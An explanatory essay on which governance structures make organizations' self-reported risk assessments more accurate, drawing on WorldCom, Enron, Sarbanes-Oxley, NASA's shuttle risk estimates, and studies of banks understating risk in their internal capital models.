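# Which governance structures make organizations' self-reported risk assessments more accurate

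## Who writes a company's risk report and who checks it

A self-reported risk assessment is an organization's published statement of how likely and how serious the harms from its activities are. Examples include a bank's estimate of how much it could lose on its trades and the section on risks to the business in a company's annual report. More recently, frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have begun publishing assessments of the risks from their own products.

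The people who write a company's risk report usually know more about the danger than outsiders do, and they often have reasons to understate it. Corporate governance is the set of rules and offices that determine who runs a company and who oversees those people. Parts of it exist mainly to keep company reports accurate. Most of the research on how well they do this concerns financial accounts.

### One figure on its way to the public

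In its filings throughout 2001, the American telephone company WorldCom reported line costs of about 42% of revenue. Line costs, which are what a telephone company spends to carry calls and data, made up about half of WorldCom's expenses. The figure mattered for judging risk as well as past results, because demand was weakening across the industry and investors could read a steady ratio as a sign that the slump was not reducing WorldCom's profits. The actual ratio typically exceeded 50%. After the company collapsed in 2002, three directors who had just joined its board investigated and found more than $9 billion of false or unsupported accounting entries made between 1999 and 2002 (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003, *Report of Investigation*).

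WorldCom's staff accountants had the evidence because they typed in the entries that reduced the company's reported costs, often round sums of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars without supporting documents. They could have refused, or told someone outside their chain of command. A handful did refuse and some complained to their supervisors, but nobody took effective action until the spring of 2002. Many believed they would lose their jobs if they objected forcefully to the chief financial officer's orders, and the company was one of the best-paying employers in its part of Mississippi. When one employee asked about a large discrepancy, the head of general accounting reportedly threatened to throw him out of a window if he showed the numbers to the auditors.

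Managers turn the ledger into a report, and they have more room than anyone else to change it. Scott Sullivan, WorldCom's chief financial officer, started with the reserves, which are money a company sets aside for bills it expects. If the bills come in lower, the company may release the surplus, which reduces that period's expenses. WorldCom's managers held back some surpluses and released them in quarters when they wanted better results. This is earnings management, the use of accounting discretion to make profits look better or smoother than they are. The managers also released reserves without checking whether any surplus existed, and by the end of 2000 the reserves had nearly run out.

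From early 2001 Sullivan had the staff record line costs as assets, as if the company had bought equipment with the money. An ordinary expense reduces profit at once, while the cost of an asset reduces it gradually over several years. In the second quarter of 2001 the staff reclassified $560 million of line costs, which turned a pre-tax loss of $401 million into a profit of $159 million.

Much of the pressure came from the chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, who had promised Wall Street double-digit growth. Ebbers also had large personal debts backed by his WorldCom shares, so a fall in the share price would have brought demands for cash that he could not meet. Beresford and colleagues could not interview Ebbers or Sullivan. Sullivan had said that Ebbers knew about the line-cost entries, but the investigators had no direct evidence that he did.

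Internal controls are routines meant to prevent or catch errors and fraud, such as a rule that nobody may book a large sum without a supporting document. At WorldCom, a spoken instruction or an e-mail from a senior manager was apparently enough to book hundreds of millions of dollars. A gap like that is a material weakness, a flaw in controls serious enough to let a significant misstatement through. The accounting firm KPMG (2003) described WorldCom's material weaknesses in a June 2003 letter to the company.

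Internal audit is a team inside the company that checks its controls and reports to both management and the board. WorldCom's team answered in most respects to Sullivan, whose entries it would have had to question, and until 2002 its work generally did not cover financial reporting. When the team began reviewing line costs in July 2001, the company's controller had it locked out of the part of the accounting system that held the head-office adjustments. The team still uncovered the entries in the spring of 2002, shortly after Ebbers had resigned, despite Sullivan's attempts to discourage it.

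The board of directors oversees the company for its shareholders and can dismiss its executives, as WorldCom's board dismissed Sullivan after the entries were discovered. An independent director is a board member with no job at the company and no material business tie to it. A retired banker who receives only a director's fee would normally qualify, but a lawyer who also earns consulting fees from the company would not. The audit committee is the board committee that oversees financial reporting and the company's auditors. WorldCom's audit committee met for as little as three to five hours a year.

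Directors from outside the company depend on what managers show them. The OECD notes in its principles of corporate governance that such directors do not typically have the same access to information as key managers, and it recommends direct contact with people such as the internal auditor and the head of risk management. WorldCom's outside directors had almost no contact with employees beyond the presentations at board meetings, and they do not appear to have known of the fraud. Nearly all had come from companies that WorldCom had bought, and they deferred to Ebbers so much that they approved more than $400 million in company loans and guarantees to let him keep his shares. Beresford and colleagues thought a board closer to the business might have questioned the figures for capital spending. Managers were cutting that spending much more than the reports showed, because line costs disguised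 as capital spending raised the reported total.

An outside auditor is a separate organization that checks a company's report against evidence and publishes or certifies a conclusion. It can demand changes, withhold its approval or take a dispute to the audit committee, though doing so can put its fee at risk. WorldCom's auditor was the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which relied heavily on the company's controls and did little testing of the entries themselves. WorldCom's managers refused Andersen access to the computerized ledger and altered documents before handing them over. Andersen had privately rated WorldCom a "maximum risk" client, but it didn't tell the audit committee about the rating or how little managers were cooperating.

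Investors see the report late in the process and cannot edit it. They can sell their shares or ask questions, but their expectations also put pressure on the managers who prepare the next report. At WorldCom, the whole reporting effort went into meeting growth targets that the executives themselves had announced. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator, receives the filings and can sue over false ones. On June 25, 2002, WorldCom announced that it would restate its accounts, meaning correct figures it had already published, because it had wrongly moved $3.852 billion out of line costs. The SEC sued the next day.

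### Enron and the law of 2002

WorldCom was the second such collapse within a year. Enron, an energy trader, had filed for bankruptcy on December 2, 2001. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*, Enron's own inquiry blamed management, the board, the company's lawyers and Andersen, which was also Enron's auditor.

Enron's trouble came from partnerships that its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran on the side and that did business with the company. William Powers, the law school dean who led the inquiry, explained one of the arrangements in testimony printed in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 107-773*. Enron held volatile investments and did not want to report losses on them. A company can hedge against such losses by paying an outsider to bear them. Enron made its hedges with entities whose main asset was Enron's own stock, so it would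 have been paying itself. When the investments and the stock fell together, the entities could not pay. In notes of one meeting, the corporate secretary wrote, "Does not transfer economic risk but transfers P+L volatility" (P+L is profit and loss).

Powers estimated that these transactions inflated Enron's earnings by more than $1 billion over fifteen months, more than 70% of what the company reported for the period. In November 2001 Enron also restated its accounts back to 1997 because of errors in accounting for other partnerships. The restatement cut net income for 1997 to 2000 by $508 million, nearly a fifth of the original total, and raised the debt reported for each of those years by more than $550 million.

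WorldCom's directors did not know what was happening, whereas Enron's board knew that Fastow would be on both sides of the deals and approved the arrangement, relying on controls that nobody applied properly. Andersen had helped design the accounting, and it billed $5.7 million for advice on the partnerships on top of its regular audit fees. Enron's filings discussed the partnerships at some length, but so obscurely that readers could not tell what was going on. Management "spent considerable time and effort" on telling shareholders as little as possible, according to the inquiry, as quoted in CNN/Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002).

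The two failures prompted a new law, as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, recounts in GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025). The U.S. Congress' *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* became law on July 30 of that year, five weeks after WorldCom's announcement. Its main requirements for the accuracy of reports are these:

- Stock exchanges must refuse to list a company unless every member of its audit committee is an independent director, who may take no consulting or advisory fee from the company. The committee appoints, pays and oversees the outside auditor. It must also give employees a confidential, anonymous way to raise concerns about accounting.
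- The chief executive and the chief financial officer must sign a certificate with each annual and quarterly report. They confirm that they have reviewed it and that, as far as they know, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no misleading omission. They must also have told the auditor and the audit committee about serious flaws in the controls and about any fraud involving management.
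- Each annual report must include management's own assessment of the internal controls over financial reporting, and the outside auditor must give an opinion on that assessment.
- A new private nonprofit body under the SEC's supervision, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, registers audit firms, sets their standards, inspects their work and can discipline them. Only two of its five members may be accountants by qualification, and none may share in an audit firm's profits.

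The Act also requires the SEC to review every listed company's filings at least once every three years. Several of these provisions correspond to failures at WorldCom, where employees saw no safe way to raise concerns and the auditor withheld its own concerns from the audit committee. But formal requirements have limits. Beresford and colleagues observed that WorldCom's board had satisfied many of the governance checklists of its day, at least in form.

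Congress later narrowed the law. Since 2010, companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands have not needed the auditor's opinion on their controls, and since 2012 many newly listed companies have been exempt for up to five years. In September 2026 the oversight board voted to ease QC 1000, its quality control standard for audit firms (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*). The SEC approved the changes in November, and the standard takes effect on December 15 (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*).

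### Why the evidence comes mostly from company accounts

The Act and the stock exchanges' later rules on boards made many companies change their governance at about the same time. Researchers could compare the same companies' reports before and after the changes, or compare companies that had to comply with others that did not. Few other kinds of risk report offer as much material. GAO started its study from SEC data on 8,085 public companies, all of which file the same forms and, if they are American, generally follow the same accounting rules.

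Another advantage of accounts is that many of their errors eventually come out. A restatement gives researchers both the original figure and the corrected one, so they can see which companies got it wrong and by how much. GAO cites a count of 888 restatements for 2022 and 2023. Restatements are fairly rare in any one year. Between 2014 and 2016, an average of 1.5% of the largest companies issued a material restatement each year, compared with 4% of "emerging growth companies", which are generally younger. Most restatements involve no proven dishonesty. In another count that GAO cites, 312 of 18,797 restatements between 1995 and 2020, less than 2%, were associated with fraud.

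Many studies look at whether a company's controls are sound, but a company with strong controls can still misreport, and one with weak controls can report accurately. "Compliance is not the same as accuracy," the University of Delaware's Cunningham told a congressional hearing covered in Thomson Reuters' *House Panel Revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as Smaller Companies Cite Rising Burdens*. Restatements are a closer measure of accuracy, but they include only the errors that somebody found. Until June 2002, a researcher counting restatements would have had no reason to doubt WorldCom's 42%.

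## What makes a risk report accurate, and how accuracy can be measured

A report is accurate if it closely matches the true state of affairs, whatever its authors intended. The people who produced WorldCom's 42% figure knew it was false, but many inaccurate reports have honest authors. A report can be inaccurate in three ways.

A chemical plant that publishes its yearly chance of a large leak can report it inaccurately in three ways. If the manager believes the chance is 1% but writes 0.1%, the report fails on honesty, which requires authors to write what they believe and leave out nothing they know to matter. If the manager believes the 0.1% figure but plants with that rating have large leaks in 1% of years, the report fails on calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If the manager correctly works out the chance of a burst pipe but never thinks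 of a flood, the report fails on completeness.

A remedy for one of these failures may not help with the others. The threat of prison may stop a manager from publishing a number they do not believe. It may also prompt some extra checking, but it cannot show a sincere manager which way the number is wrong. A record of past forecasts may improve the estimate for burst pipes without prompting anyone to consider floods. An engineer who once worked at a flooded plant could point out the flood risk, but the manager could still cut it from the published version.

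### Executives who believed their own forecasts

To observe sincere error, researchers need people who have little reason to lie and an outcome that anyone can look up. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013) asked finance executives, mostly chief financial officers, to forecast the next year's return on the S&P 500, an index of American shares. They repeated the survey every quarter from June 2001 to March 2011. Each executive gave a best guess, a low figure and a high figure. Executives were asked to choose the low figure so that the return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below it, and the high figure so that the return had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding it.

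If the executives had been well calibrated, the actual return would have fallen within their forecast ranges 80% of the time. Across 13,346 forecasts, it did so 36.3% of the time. The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide, whereas the middle 80% of actual yearly returns between 1950 and 2011 spanned 42.2 points. Even in the calm years from 2003 to 2006, the actual return fell within the ranges only 59% of the time.

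Dishonesty is unlikely to explain the narrow ranges. The executives did not have to give their names, and they had no obvious reason to feign certainty about the stock market. Ben-David and colleagues also checked whether the executives were bad with numbers. One survey asked how many years $1 would take to reach $1 million if it doubled every year (the answer is 20). Executives who guessed badly were no more likely than the others to give narrow ranges.

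Usually only 5% to 8% of the executives invited to take the survey replied. The thousands of forecasts also cover just 40 yearly returns, which overlap because the survey was quarterly. But the standard error, which allows for the overlap, is about 8 percentage points, far too small to explain a shortfall of more than 40. The same error affected executives' forecasts for their own businesses, since those who gave narrow ranges for the market tended to give narrow ranges for their companies' projects.

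Feedback helped only a little. In *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020) extended the survey data to 2017 and followed executives who answered repeatedly. The executives' average best guess was a return of about 5%, which matched the market's actual return, so they were not too optimistic, but they were too sure of their forecasts. In surveys from the third quarter of 2011 on, their ranges contained the outcome only 24% of the time. After a miss, they widened their next range by about 2 percentage points, from a starting width of about 12, and by the ninth miss they did not widen it at all.

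The certificate that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires would not catch this kind of error, because an executive whose range is a third as wide as it should be can still swear that the report is true to the best of his or her knowledge.

### The odds of losing a space shuttle

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing its crew of seven. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the official inquiry's report, compares estimates by people at NASA of the odds of losing a shuttle. Working engineers put the odds at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, and management put them at 1 in 100,000. Feynman noted that at management's odds, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one.

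The estimates for the main engines alone varied nearly as much. NASA's managers gave 1 in 100,000, while the engineers at the Marshall center who reported to them gave 1 in 300. An independent engineer who advised NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, gave 1 in 10,000, so the split was not simply between engineers and managers. The two lowest estimates came from NASA's managers and Rocketdyne, who both had an interest in defending the engines.

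NASA also had a record of comparable events and set it aside. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type that lifted the shuttle. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate of the failure rate for mature designs, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no people. Because the shuttle did, they wrote, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0."

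Feynman offered two explanations for management's number. The managers may have been dishonest, assuring the government of success to keep the funding coming, or they may have believed the number, which would mean that they hardly communicated with their own engineers.

The appendix's account of the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster rockets' joints, suggests, but does not prove, that officials sincerely believed their assessments. Hot gas had eroded some of the rings on earlier flights, though the design allowed for no erosion. On one flight, the gas had eaten a third of the way through a ring's radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut to the full radius, so officials concluded that they had "a safety factor of three." Feynman compared this to a bridge on which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. Such a bridge has no safety factor, because the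 beam should not have cracked.

Officials seem to have believed this argument, because they used it with one another when deciding whether it was safe to fly. They would not have needed to do that if they only wanted to fool Congress. But the belief was also convenient. Feynman thought NASA loosened its criteria, often by seemingly logical steps, because engineers could not work fast enough to meet the original ones and keep to the launch schedule.

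Honesty is harder to define for an organization than for a person, because the people who know about a danger may not be the ones who sign the report. NASA's official risk figure left out what many of its own engineers believed, whether or not any manager lied. A way for the engineers to get their estimate to Congress or the astronauts would have helped even if no manager had lied, in which case punishing liars would have done nothing.

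The engineers' estimate was probably too low as well. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) uses thirty years of flight experience to recalculate the risk at each stage of the program. The risk barely fell over the first 25 flights because NASA had not dealt with its main causes. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reports the recalculated risk for the first flight as 1 in 12. It also estimates what a detailed analysis would have found just before Challenger's last flight, by leaving out what NASA learned from losing Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. The true risk at that point was about five times that estimate.

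The hindsight figure of 1 in 12 also comes from a model. If the risk had been that high on every flight, the chance of 24 safe flights before the accident would have been only about 12%. The shuttle program's manager, John Shannon, said of the real risk that "there was no way to know at the time," in an interview relayed by collectSPACE. That is partly true. NASA could have made the thousandfold correction from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 by asking its engineers, but much of the further eightfold correction to 1 in 12 probably had to wait for the accidents.

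Nuclear power provides a clearer example of an incomplete risk assessment. The Reactor Safety Study, the first detailed analysis of its kind, estimated the chance of a core melting at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Benjamin and colleagues count three such accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, or 1 per 5,000 reactor-years. The core at Three Mile Island melted mainly because the control room lacked adequate diagnostic equipment, and Chernobyl resulted from operator actions of a kind that analysts did not yet model. Only Fukushima was caused by a danger the study had covered. Counting that accident alone gives a rate of 1 in 15,000, close to the study's estimate.

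Three accidents are a small sample, and two of them happened outside the United States, while the study was about American reactors. Still, the pattern is consistent with a report that was about right on the dangers it considered but underestimated the total risk. Benjamin and colleagues suggest adding a margin to any calculated risk, based on how much past calculations underestimated the risk of similar systems.

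### Errors that came to light

Interviews like Feynman's are impractical for thousands of companies, so researchers who compare governance structures usually count restatements. But the share of companies that restate is the share that misreport multiplied by the share of those that get caught. *The Importance of Separating the Probability of Committing and Detecting Misstatements* re-examines three earlier restatement studies and finds that estimating the two probabilities separately matters.

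Counting restatements can reverse a finding, because companies restate only when their misreporting is caught. Suppose that 10% of companies misreport and 30% of those get caught, so 3% restate. A new kind of audit committee then cuts misreporting to 8% and raises detection to 50%, so 4% restate. Reports have become more accurate, but a researcher who counts restatements would conclude the opposite.

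Restatements are also a poor measure of honesty, because few involve fraud. Even among those serious enough to make the old accounts unreliable, only 7% involved fraud from 2013 to 2022, according to *Financial Restatement Trends in the United States*, a report by the audit profession's own policy body, the Center for Audit Quality. Many of the rest may result from a lack of accounting resources. *Accounting Restatements* measures those resources by how late a company files its annual report and how many spelling mistakes the report contains, and finds that companies with better resources restate less. With resources included in the analysis, the factors that earlier studies had interpreted as motives to misreport explain less, especially for restatements that a database had flagged as irregular.

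Counting proven frauds measures dishonesty more directly, but the records have errors and gaps. *Measuring Accounting Fraud and Irregularities Using Public and Private Enforcement* finds that many restatements labeled fraudulent in a widely used database lack a credible allegation of fraud, while many frauds never led to a restatement. Karpoff, Koester and colleagues (2017), in *Proxies and databases in financial misconduct research*, checked the main databases against 1,243 cases in which regulators had acted. A study's result can depend on which database the researcher used.

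It would be better for someone independent to measure the same company again. That rarely happens on a large scale, but something close to it followed the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of both Enron and WorldCom. Andersen's former clients faced extra scrutiny, which exposed frauds that had begun earlier. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) used this to estimate how much fraud normally stays hidden. Suppose the scrutiny found fraud at 9% of Andersen's former clients, while ordinary checks found it at 3% of other companies. If the two groups had been equally honest beforehand, ordinary checks were catching at most a third of the frauds, since the extra scrutiny may have missed some too.

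Dyck and colleagues estimate that only about one fraud in three is detected in normal times, and that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in a given year. The estimate depends on Arthur Andersen's clients having been similar to other auditors' clients. If it is roughly right, researchers who study known frauds see only a minority of all frauds, and that minority may not be typical.

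### Abnormal accruals

Many studies look for signs of manipulation in the accounts themselves rather than waiting for it to be discovered. Profit reflects amounts for which no cash has yet moved, such as a sale on credit before the customer pays or a reserve for a bill that hasn't arrived. Accruals are the difference between a company's profit and the cash from its operations. Managers have to estimate many accruals, which leaves room for earnings management.

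The usual approach is to predict what a company's accruals would normally be and treat the remainder as suspicious. The most common formula is the modified Jones model:

normal accruals = a × (1/A) + b × (ΔREV − ΔREC) + c × PPE

abnormal accruals = total accruals − normal accruals

- A is the company's total assets at the end of the previous year. Researchers divide total accruals and the other quantities below by A, so that large and small companies are comparable.
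- ΔREV is the change in revenue since the previous year.
- ΔREC is the change in receivables, the money that customers owe.
- PPE is property, plant and equipment, before any deduction for wear.
- a, b and c are coefficients that the researcher estimates from the company's other years, or from other companies in the same industry.

Growing sales normally bring more unpaid invoices and more stock, so accruals tend to rise with revenue. Depreciation is a cost that uses no cash, so having a lot of equipment pushes a company's accruals down. The model subtracts the change in receivables because a manager who invents sales has to record them as unpaid. If total accruals are 5% of assets and the model predicts 2%, abnormal accruals are 3% of assets.

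The modified Jones model is a very noisy measure of dishonesty. It treats every increase in credit sales as suspect, so a company that honestly gives its customers longer to pay looks like a manipulator. The textbook chapter *Earnings management* repeats a well-known check from 1995, testing one randomly chosen year for each of 1,000 companies. The test should raise a false alarm 5% of the time, but the model flagged 8.2% of those years for inflated profits and 9% for deflated ones. Part of the excess probably comes from a statistical shortcut that researchers can correct.

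Missed cases are the bigger problem. When the chapter's code adds false profits of known size to the accounts, the models generally detect well under half of the manipulations smaller than 10% of assets. Real manipulations can be far smaller. According to the SEC, the eye-care company Bausch & Lomb overstated its 1993 profit by at least $17.6 million, or 11%, which was about 0.7% of its assets.

Jones, Krishnan and Melendrez (2007) tested models of abnormal accruals on 118 companies that the SEC had charged with fraud, all of which had overstated their income. In 27% to 39% of cases, depending on the model, abnormal accruals were negative, which would suggest that the company had understated its income. Total accruals, which require no model, were associated with whether a company had committed fraud, but the modified Jones measure was not, though that measure did tend to be higher where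 the fraud was larger. Another method, which measures how well accruals match the cash flows of the years around them, was more closely associated with both the occurrence and the size of fraud.

Accruals, the difference between profit and operating cash flow, can fail to reveal even a huge fraud, as WorldCom shows. The company's release of reserves would have raised accruals because it increased profit without bringing in cash. But its reclassification of line costs as equipment would have left accruals almost unchanged. Recording those payments as investment instead of operating costs raised profit and reported operating cash flow by about the same amount.

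*Distinguishing accruals-based from real-based earnings management* (Gerakos, Rabe and Resutek, 2025) explains that researchers still disagree about what the literature as a whole shows. One critic, the accounting scholar Ray Ball, finds it implausible that academics using published figures can detect widespread distortions that auditors with far better information miss. Intent is also hard to establish, because if a company underestimates its bad debts by $10, next year's profit will be $10 lower whether the first figure was a lie or a poor guess. Managers can also raise profit by cutting the advertising budget, which changes cash rather than accruals. A study that finds lower abnormal accruals under some board structure is therefore weak evidence that the structure made anyone more honest.

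### Frequent losses and rare disasters

The most direct way to check a risk estimate is to wait and see what happens. How well this works depends on how often the event is expected to occur.

Many banks calculate a one-day 99% loss limit, an amount that their trading losses should exceed on only one day in a hundred. They have a motive to set it too low, because a lower limit reduces the capital they need. A year has about 250 trading days, so losses should exceed an accurate limit, which is called a breach, about 2.5 times a year. If the days are independent, the chance of exactly k breaches is C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250−k), where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days from 250. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, which sets international standards for bank supervisors, tabulates these probabilities. The table below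 gives the chance of at least a certain number of breaches if the limit covers 99% of days, as the bank reports, and if it covers only 98% or 97%.

| Breaches in 250 days | Limit covers 99% | Limit covers 98% | Limit covers 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 10.8% | 56.1% | 87.2% |
| 7 or more | 1.4% | 23.6% | 62.5% |
| 8 or more | 0.4% | 13.1% | 47.6% |
| 10 or more | under 0.1% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

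Seven or eight breaches in one year are therefore strong evidence against the bank's figure, but any single cut-off will misclassify some models. A supervisor who rejects every model with five or more breaches will reject more than a tenth of the accurate ones, and one who waits for seven will pass three-quarters of the models that cover only 98% of days. So the Basel Committee sorts results into green (up to four breaches), amber (five to nine) and red (ten or more) zones. Before acting on an amber result, the supervisor should encourage the bank to supply more information about its model.

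The breach count can still mislead. Losses tend to cluster in a crisis, which breaks the assumption that days are independent. Fee income can also offset trading losses and hide a bad model, so banks must count breaches twice, once with actual results and once with the results they would have had if they had not changed the previous evening's positions. The higher count applies. Neither count shows whether a bank with too many breaches lied or made a mistake.

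The chemical plant that reports a 0.1% yearly chance of disaster when the true chance is 1% would probably go ten years without one. The probability of ten years without a disaster is 0.999^10, or 0.990, if the report is right, and 0.99^10, or 0.904, if the true chance is 1%. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely would, after ten such years, put the chance that the report is right at 52%. A 1% yearly risk could be rejected by the usual statistical standard only after 299 years without a disaster, when the probability of such a run falls below 5%. Watching thirty plants for ten years would provide as much evidence, but only if the plants were alike and their disasters were independent. An estimate of the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI is at least as hard to check this way.

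NASA's managers mistakenly took a run of safe shuttle flights as proof of safety. The chance that all 24 flights before the Challenger accident would be safe was 99.98% under management's risk estimate and 79% under the engineers', so the record was only weak evidence for management's estimate. The loss of the 25th flight was a thousand times more likely under the engineers' estimate. A disaster is much stronger evidence about a risk estimate than a year without one, but that evidence comes only after people have died.

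Smaller failures happen more often and can be counted sooner. The eroded O-rings were one such warning. Feynman also used the shuttle's main engines to show how to estimate risk from smaller failures. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds, mostly in tests, and had failed seriously perhaps 16 times, with only three of those failures in the second half of that time. Feynman thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, which is 500 missions of 500 seconds each. That made the chance of an unforeseen failure about 1 in 500 per engine per mission. Since the shuttle had three engines but could survive some failures, Feynman saw no grounds for putting the risk to a mission below 1 in 500. That is 200 times management's figure, and it leaves out the problems engineers knew about but had not solved.

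## Why organizations understate risk: evidence from banks' own models

Banks offer the closest available test of whether organizations understate risk when they benefit from a low estimate. Regulators let large banks estimate some of their own risks, and a lower estimate reduces the capital a bank must have. Researchers can then compare the estimates with actual trading losses and unpaid loans, which happen often enough to count.

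### How a low estimate raises returns

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from shareholders, including profits it has kept. Losses reduce capital first, so depositors are safer when the bank has more of it. Shareholders often prefer less, because the same profit is then a higher return on their investment.

The first international agreement on bank capital, reached in 1988, put loans into a few broad classes with a fixed capital requirement for each. Banks could raise their returns by making the riskiest loans in a class. The second agreement, Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, was meant to remove that incentive by letting banks use their own models to estimate the chance that a borrower will default within a year. A formula converts the estimate into a risk weight, the percentage of the loan that counts toward the requirement. The bank must have capital equal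 to at least 8% of the weighted amount.

Suppose a bank has lent €1 billion without collateral to companies that each have a 0.54% chance of default. The formula gives a risk weight of about 76%, so the bank needs about €61 million of capital. If the bank reports 0.38% instead, the risk weight falls to 65% and the bank needs only about €52 million. If the loans earn €6 million a year, the lower estimate raises the shareholders' return from 9.9% to 11.6%, ignoring interest on the extra €9 million that the bank must borrow. The loans are as risky as before, but the bank has about €9 million less capital to absorb losses.

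A bank's capital requirement for trading depends on its estimate of its one-day 99% loss limit. Regulators multiply this limit by the square root of 10 to convert it to a ten-day limit, then multiply the result by at least 3. A bank that reports a one-day limit of $100 million therefore needs at least about $949 million of capital for its trading. Reporting $80 million instead would reduce that minimum by about $190 million.

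A low estimate could still be an honest mistake. Models are based on past data, so they tend to miss the start of a crisis, when banks also lose capital. Researchers who find that weak banks underestimate risk therefore have to show that bad models or bad luck did not cause both the low estimates and the loss of capital.

### Trading losses after a fall in capital

*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) counts how often losses exceeded the limits that 16 large American, Canadian and European commercial banks reported between 2002 and 2013. This frequency is a good measure of the reports' accuracy because it does not depend on how much risk a bank takes. A bank that makes bigger bets should report a higher limit, and its losses should still exceed that limit on one day in a hundred.

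Accurate limits would have produced about 0.63 breaches per quarter. The actual average was 0.54, but it was only 0.09 from 2002 to 2006 and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009. A drop of one standard deviation in a bank's capital was associated with 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter. Begley and colleagues estimate, under some simplifying assumptions, that this corresponds to a limit about 20% too low.

The researchers compared each bank with its own average to allow for differences in skill, and compared banks within the same quarter to allow for market shocks. Neither step rules out that some banks were less prepared for the crisis, and so both lost capital and kept using bad models. The link held when the researchers left out 2007, when outdated models would have done the most damage, and when they accounted for each bank's breaches in the preceding quarters.

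Their most inventive test uses the supervisors' green, amber and red zones. A fifth breach in a year moves a bank from green to amber, where it faces closer scrutiny and a higher capital charge. A bank with three breaches in the past three quarters can still stay green, so it has a reason to report cautiously, while a bank that already has five has less to lose from another. The two banks' models are probably similar in quality, but their incentives differ sharply. Banks that could expect to stay green averaged 0.28 breaches in the next quarter, compared with 2.38 for those already heading for amber.

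That comparison is weaker than it looks. A bank with more past breaches probably has a worse model, so some increase would appear even if every bank were honest. Begley and colleagues respond that they found no meaningful effect when they moved the threshold to other points, but only 24 of their observations were in the amber group. Most of the main result also comes from the financial crisis. Without the crisis quarters, the link between capital and breaches is indistinguishable from zero after controlling for differences between banks and between quarters. Banks had few breaches outside the crisis, so those quarters are weak evidence either way.

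### Loans that counted and loans that did not

Germany's introduction of Basel II provided a better comparison. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) covers 1,603 banks, only 45 of which chose to use their own models to set capital requirements for loans. Supervisors had to approve the models one group of loans at a time, which took years. In the meantime, a bank's own estimates could affect the capital requirements for some of its loans but not others, and the bank reported default estimates for both.

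Behn and colleagues compared banks' default estimates with actual defaults from 2008 to 2012, using the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Where the estimates did not affect capital requirements, banks predicted that 2.6% of borrowers would default within a year, and 2.2% did. Where the estimates did affect capital requirements, banks predicted 1.8%, and 2.6% defaulted. A general failure to foresee the downturn is unlikely to explain the difference, because it should have affected both groups and the difference persisted through the recovery.

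Because the borrowers in the two groups might have differed, the researchers also looked at companies that had borrowed from two banks, one of which used its estimate to set capital and the other did not yet. Both banks were estimating the chance that the same company would default in the next year. The estimates used to set capital were 22% to 29% lower.

Supervisors required at least three years of prior use before approving a model, and the approved models were better at identifying which borrowers would default. Both make it less likely that the pattern arose because banks got their most optimistic models approved first. The pattern also appeared among loans assessed with approved models alone, where banks with less capital gave the same company a lower risk estimate in the same year than better-capitalized banks did.

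The size of the error varied with the estimate. The capital formula is steepest for safe borrowers, so a small cut in a low estimate saves a lot of capital. The table divides the loans that used banks' own estimates into four equal groups.

| Reported chance of default | Actual default rate compared with the reported one | Capital needed per €100 of unsecured loans, using reports | Capital needed using actual defaults |
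|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | almost 10 times | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Over 1.1% | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Honest but noisy estimates would produce part of this pattern, because many of the lowest estimates would be low by chance. But noise should also make the highest group of estimates too high, and even those were slightly too low. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

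Interest rates suggest that the people setting them saw more risk than the banks reported. Banks charged an average of 8.8% on the loans whose estimates affected capital and 7.9% on the others, and the difference persisted for the same company in the same year. This evidence is only suggestive, because lenders may charge more for reasons other than risk, and the researchers could work out the rates, from repayment patterns and company accounts, for only a small part of the sample.

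The error was concentrated in new lending. Banks underestimated 2010 defaults by about one percentage point more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. When a group of loans moved to the new rules, the estimates for existing borrowers did not change significantly.

One possible reason is that bank staff left out unfavorable impressions of a borrower, such as doubts about its management, that a supervisor could not easily check. The understatement could also arise without dishonesty. If several banks compete to lend to a company, the one whose model happens to underestimate the risk most needs the least capital and can offer the best terms. It wins the loan, and its estimate is the one that goes into the register. Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of outright fraud. They cannot rule out this second explanation, though they think the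 interest rates are evidence against it.

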